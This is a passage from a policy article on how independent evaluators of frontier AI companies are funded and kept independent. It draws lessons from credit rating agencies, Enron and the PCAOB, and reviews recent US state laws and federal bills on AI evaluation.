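| Donors | Donors, by renewing grants | Donors, by ending grants | METR |
| Developers, through a voluntary fund | The fund's managers | Companies that stop paying in | Meta's Oversight Board |
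| Developers, through a compulsory levy | The body that assigns the work | That body, or legislators who cut the levy | Fees for US drug reviews |
| The state | The agency that employs the evaluators | The agency, or politicians who cut its budget | Nuclear inspectors |

Under the first three arrangements, a developer can also punish an evaluator by restricting its access, whoever pays. A levy or a public agency prevents this only if the law also requires developers to grant access.

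The 2008 financial crisis showed the danger of letting companies choose and pay their own assessors. Banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Many risky securities got top ratings, which investors relied on. An AI evaluator hoping for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient. Because of this incentive, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

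Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't depend on repeat business from developers, and philanthropy has paid for most of METR's work. But donors can change their minds, and many of the field's future donors will own AI shares. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic money too unpredictable and suggests that developers pool funds, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first share. Pooling would make it harder for one company to reward a favourable report, but it would work less well if the Forum, the companies' trade association, kept control of the money.

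Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. Meta put in an initial $130 million and can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Other trustees must agree before the trust ends a board member's contract. But the Board depends on Meta for new money when the trust runs low, so a fund of this type protects evaluators for a few years at a time.

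Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy, which developers would pay in advance on a sliding scale. A fund administrator would choose evaluators through a committee with fixed terms and rules on recusal. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work and wouldn't see the findings. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and they couldn't sell the company advice on fixing what they found.

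Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each pay $20 million a year into such a fund. A developer that receives a damning report still owes $20 million the next year and has no say in who evaluates it. Its main way to retaliate is to lobby for a smaller levy or looser rules, which is slower and more public than declining to renew an evaluator's contract.

American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides whether to approve them. The companies still have some influence, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the agency first negotiates the terms with the industry.

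### What financial auditing can teach

Both plans borrow from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely regulated itself, as AI evaluators do now. The change followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had published misleading accounts for years. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost a very large client by disputing the accounts.

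Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Oversight Board as a nonprofit and barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. A firm also generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or head of finance worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The Board registers auditing firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers must pay a fee to fund the Board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, approves its budget.

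The fee funds oversight of the auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Copying this system exactly for AI would therefore make bad evaluations riskier for evaluators, but they would still need to please their clients. The levy in Kalkar and colleagues' plan would also fund the evaluations themselves.

The Board's record is mixed. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, it found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The Board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still high after two decades of supervision. The Board has also had trouble with staff moving to the firms it inspects. Some of its staff leaked plans for coming inspections to the auditing firm KPMG, which had hired former Board employees, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

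These failures are a weak argument against an overseer for AI evaluators. Outsiders know that many audits are poor only because the Board inspects audits and publishes the results. No one can give a comparable figure for AI evaluations. The leak does suggest that restrictions on changing jobs should cover the overseer's staff as well as the evaluators.

### State laws and federal bills

American states have moved faster than Congress. The table, based on Kalkar and colleagues' review of the legislation, covers the main state laws and two federal proposals in their original forms.

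| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Is evaluation compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | No named body | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | A state agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | A state department, for up to five evaluators | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A federal AI centre | Twice-yearly audits |
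| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026, since revised | The Commerce Department | Yes, twice a year for very large developers |

Illinois has the strongest requirement for evaluation but the fewest provisions for checking evaluators. The law requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of developers, but names no authority to approve them. If a fee from the developer counts as financial dependence, someone else will have to pay for the audits; otherwise, developers may be able to hire whichever qualified firm they expect to be most lenient.

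California, by contrast, lets evaluators earn official status by demonstrating their expertise, independence and methods, but doesn't require developers to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification, because passing can help them in a civil lawsuit. That makes approval more valuable, so companies are also more tempted to look for a lenient evaluator. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if it lost its independence.

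Congress had passed none of its main AI bills by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each of the three leading bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators may have no fixed standard to apply. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

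The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the nuclear model because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it passed, METR, which visits by invitation, would no longer be the only outside group inside these companies. The government would need to find people able to do the job.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that the threshold for such a risk is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The draft would therefore give evaluators less official backing than the leading bills, although Anthropic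 has voluntarily opened its offices to them.

The Great American AI Act would protect evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would address the Forum's worry about retaliation, since a small nonprofit couldn't afford a long case against a company worth over a trillion dollars. But it would also protect a careless evaluator from lawsuits by people harmed by a model it had wrongly approved, so the licensing body would have to be willing to punish bad work.

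### Cost, expertise and ideology

Compulsory evaluation would be expensive, and a flat fee would hurt a small developer more than Anthropic or Google. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed sliding scale would reduce this unfairness, as would limiting the requirement to the riskiest systems. Cost is a weak objection in the case of the largest companies, which already give evaluators free tokens.

The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to solve. A federal law that covered six developers and required two assessments of each per year would require 12 company assessments a year. METR has averaged about four evaluations a year, mostly of single models. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so a twice-yearly assessment could be three models out of date before the next one. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification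 and draw engineers and auditors into it. That seems likely in the long run, but in the first years many recruits would have to come from the developers, and strict waiting periods would keep them out when evaluators needed them most.

Public funding also exposes evaluators to political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan failed in the Senate, but it showed that a guaranteed fee doesn't protect an overseer from the legislature that created it. An administration friendly to AI companies could appoint a lenient head of a new evaluation agency, and a hostile one could use the agency to punish a company it disliked. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be less exposed to political shifts and limits on public salaries. It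 would still need a government to enforce the levy.

Changing how evaluators are paid would not change the outlook that many of them share with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that this shared outlook could lead to a "monoculture". Licensing might make this worse if the first licensed evaluators wrote the test for later applicants. People can declare and sell their shares, but Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

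The best available protection is probably the Forum's second condition, that companies admit several evaluators and let them disagree in public. A group that worries mainly about loss of control and one that worries mainly about discrimination could examine the same company and publish separate conclusions. Readers could then see which findings depended on the evaluator's outlook, which they can't learn from a conflict-of-interest form. This would use more of the scarce expertise, and the company would have to trust more outsiders with its secrets.
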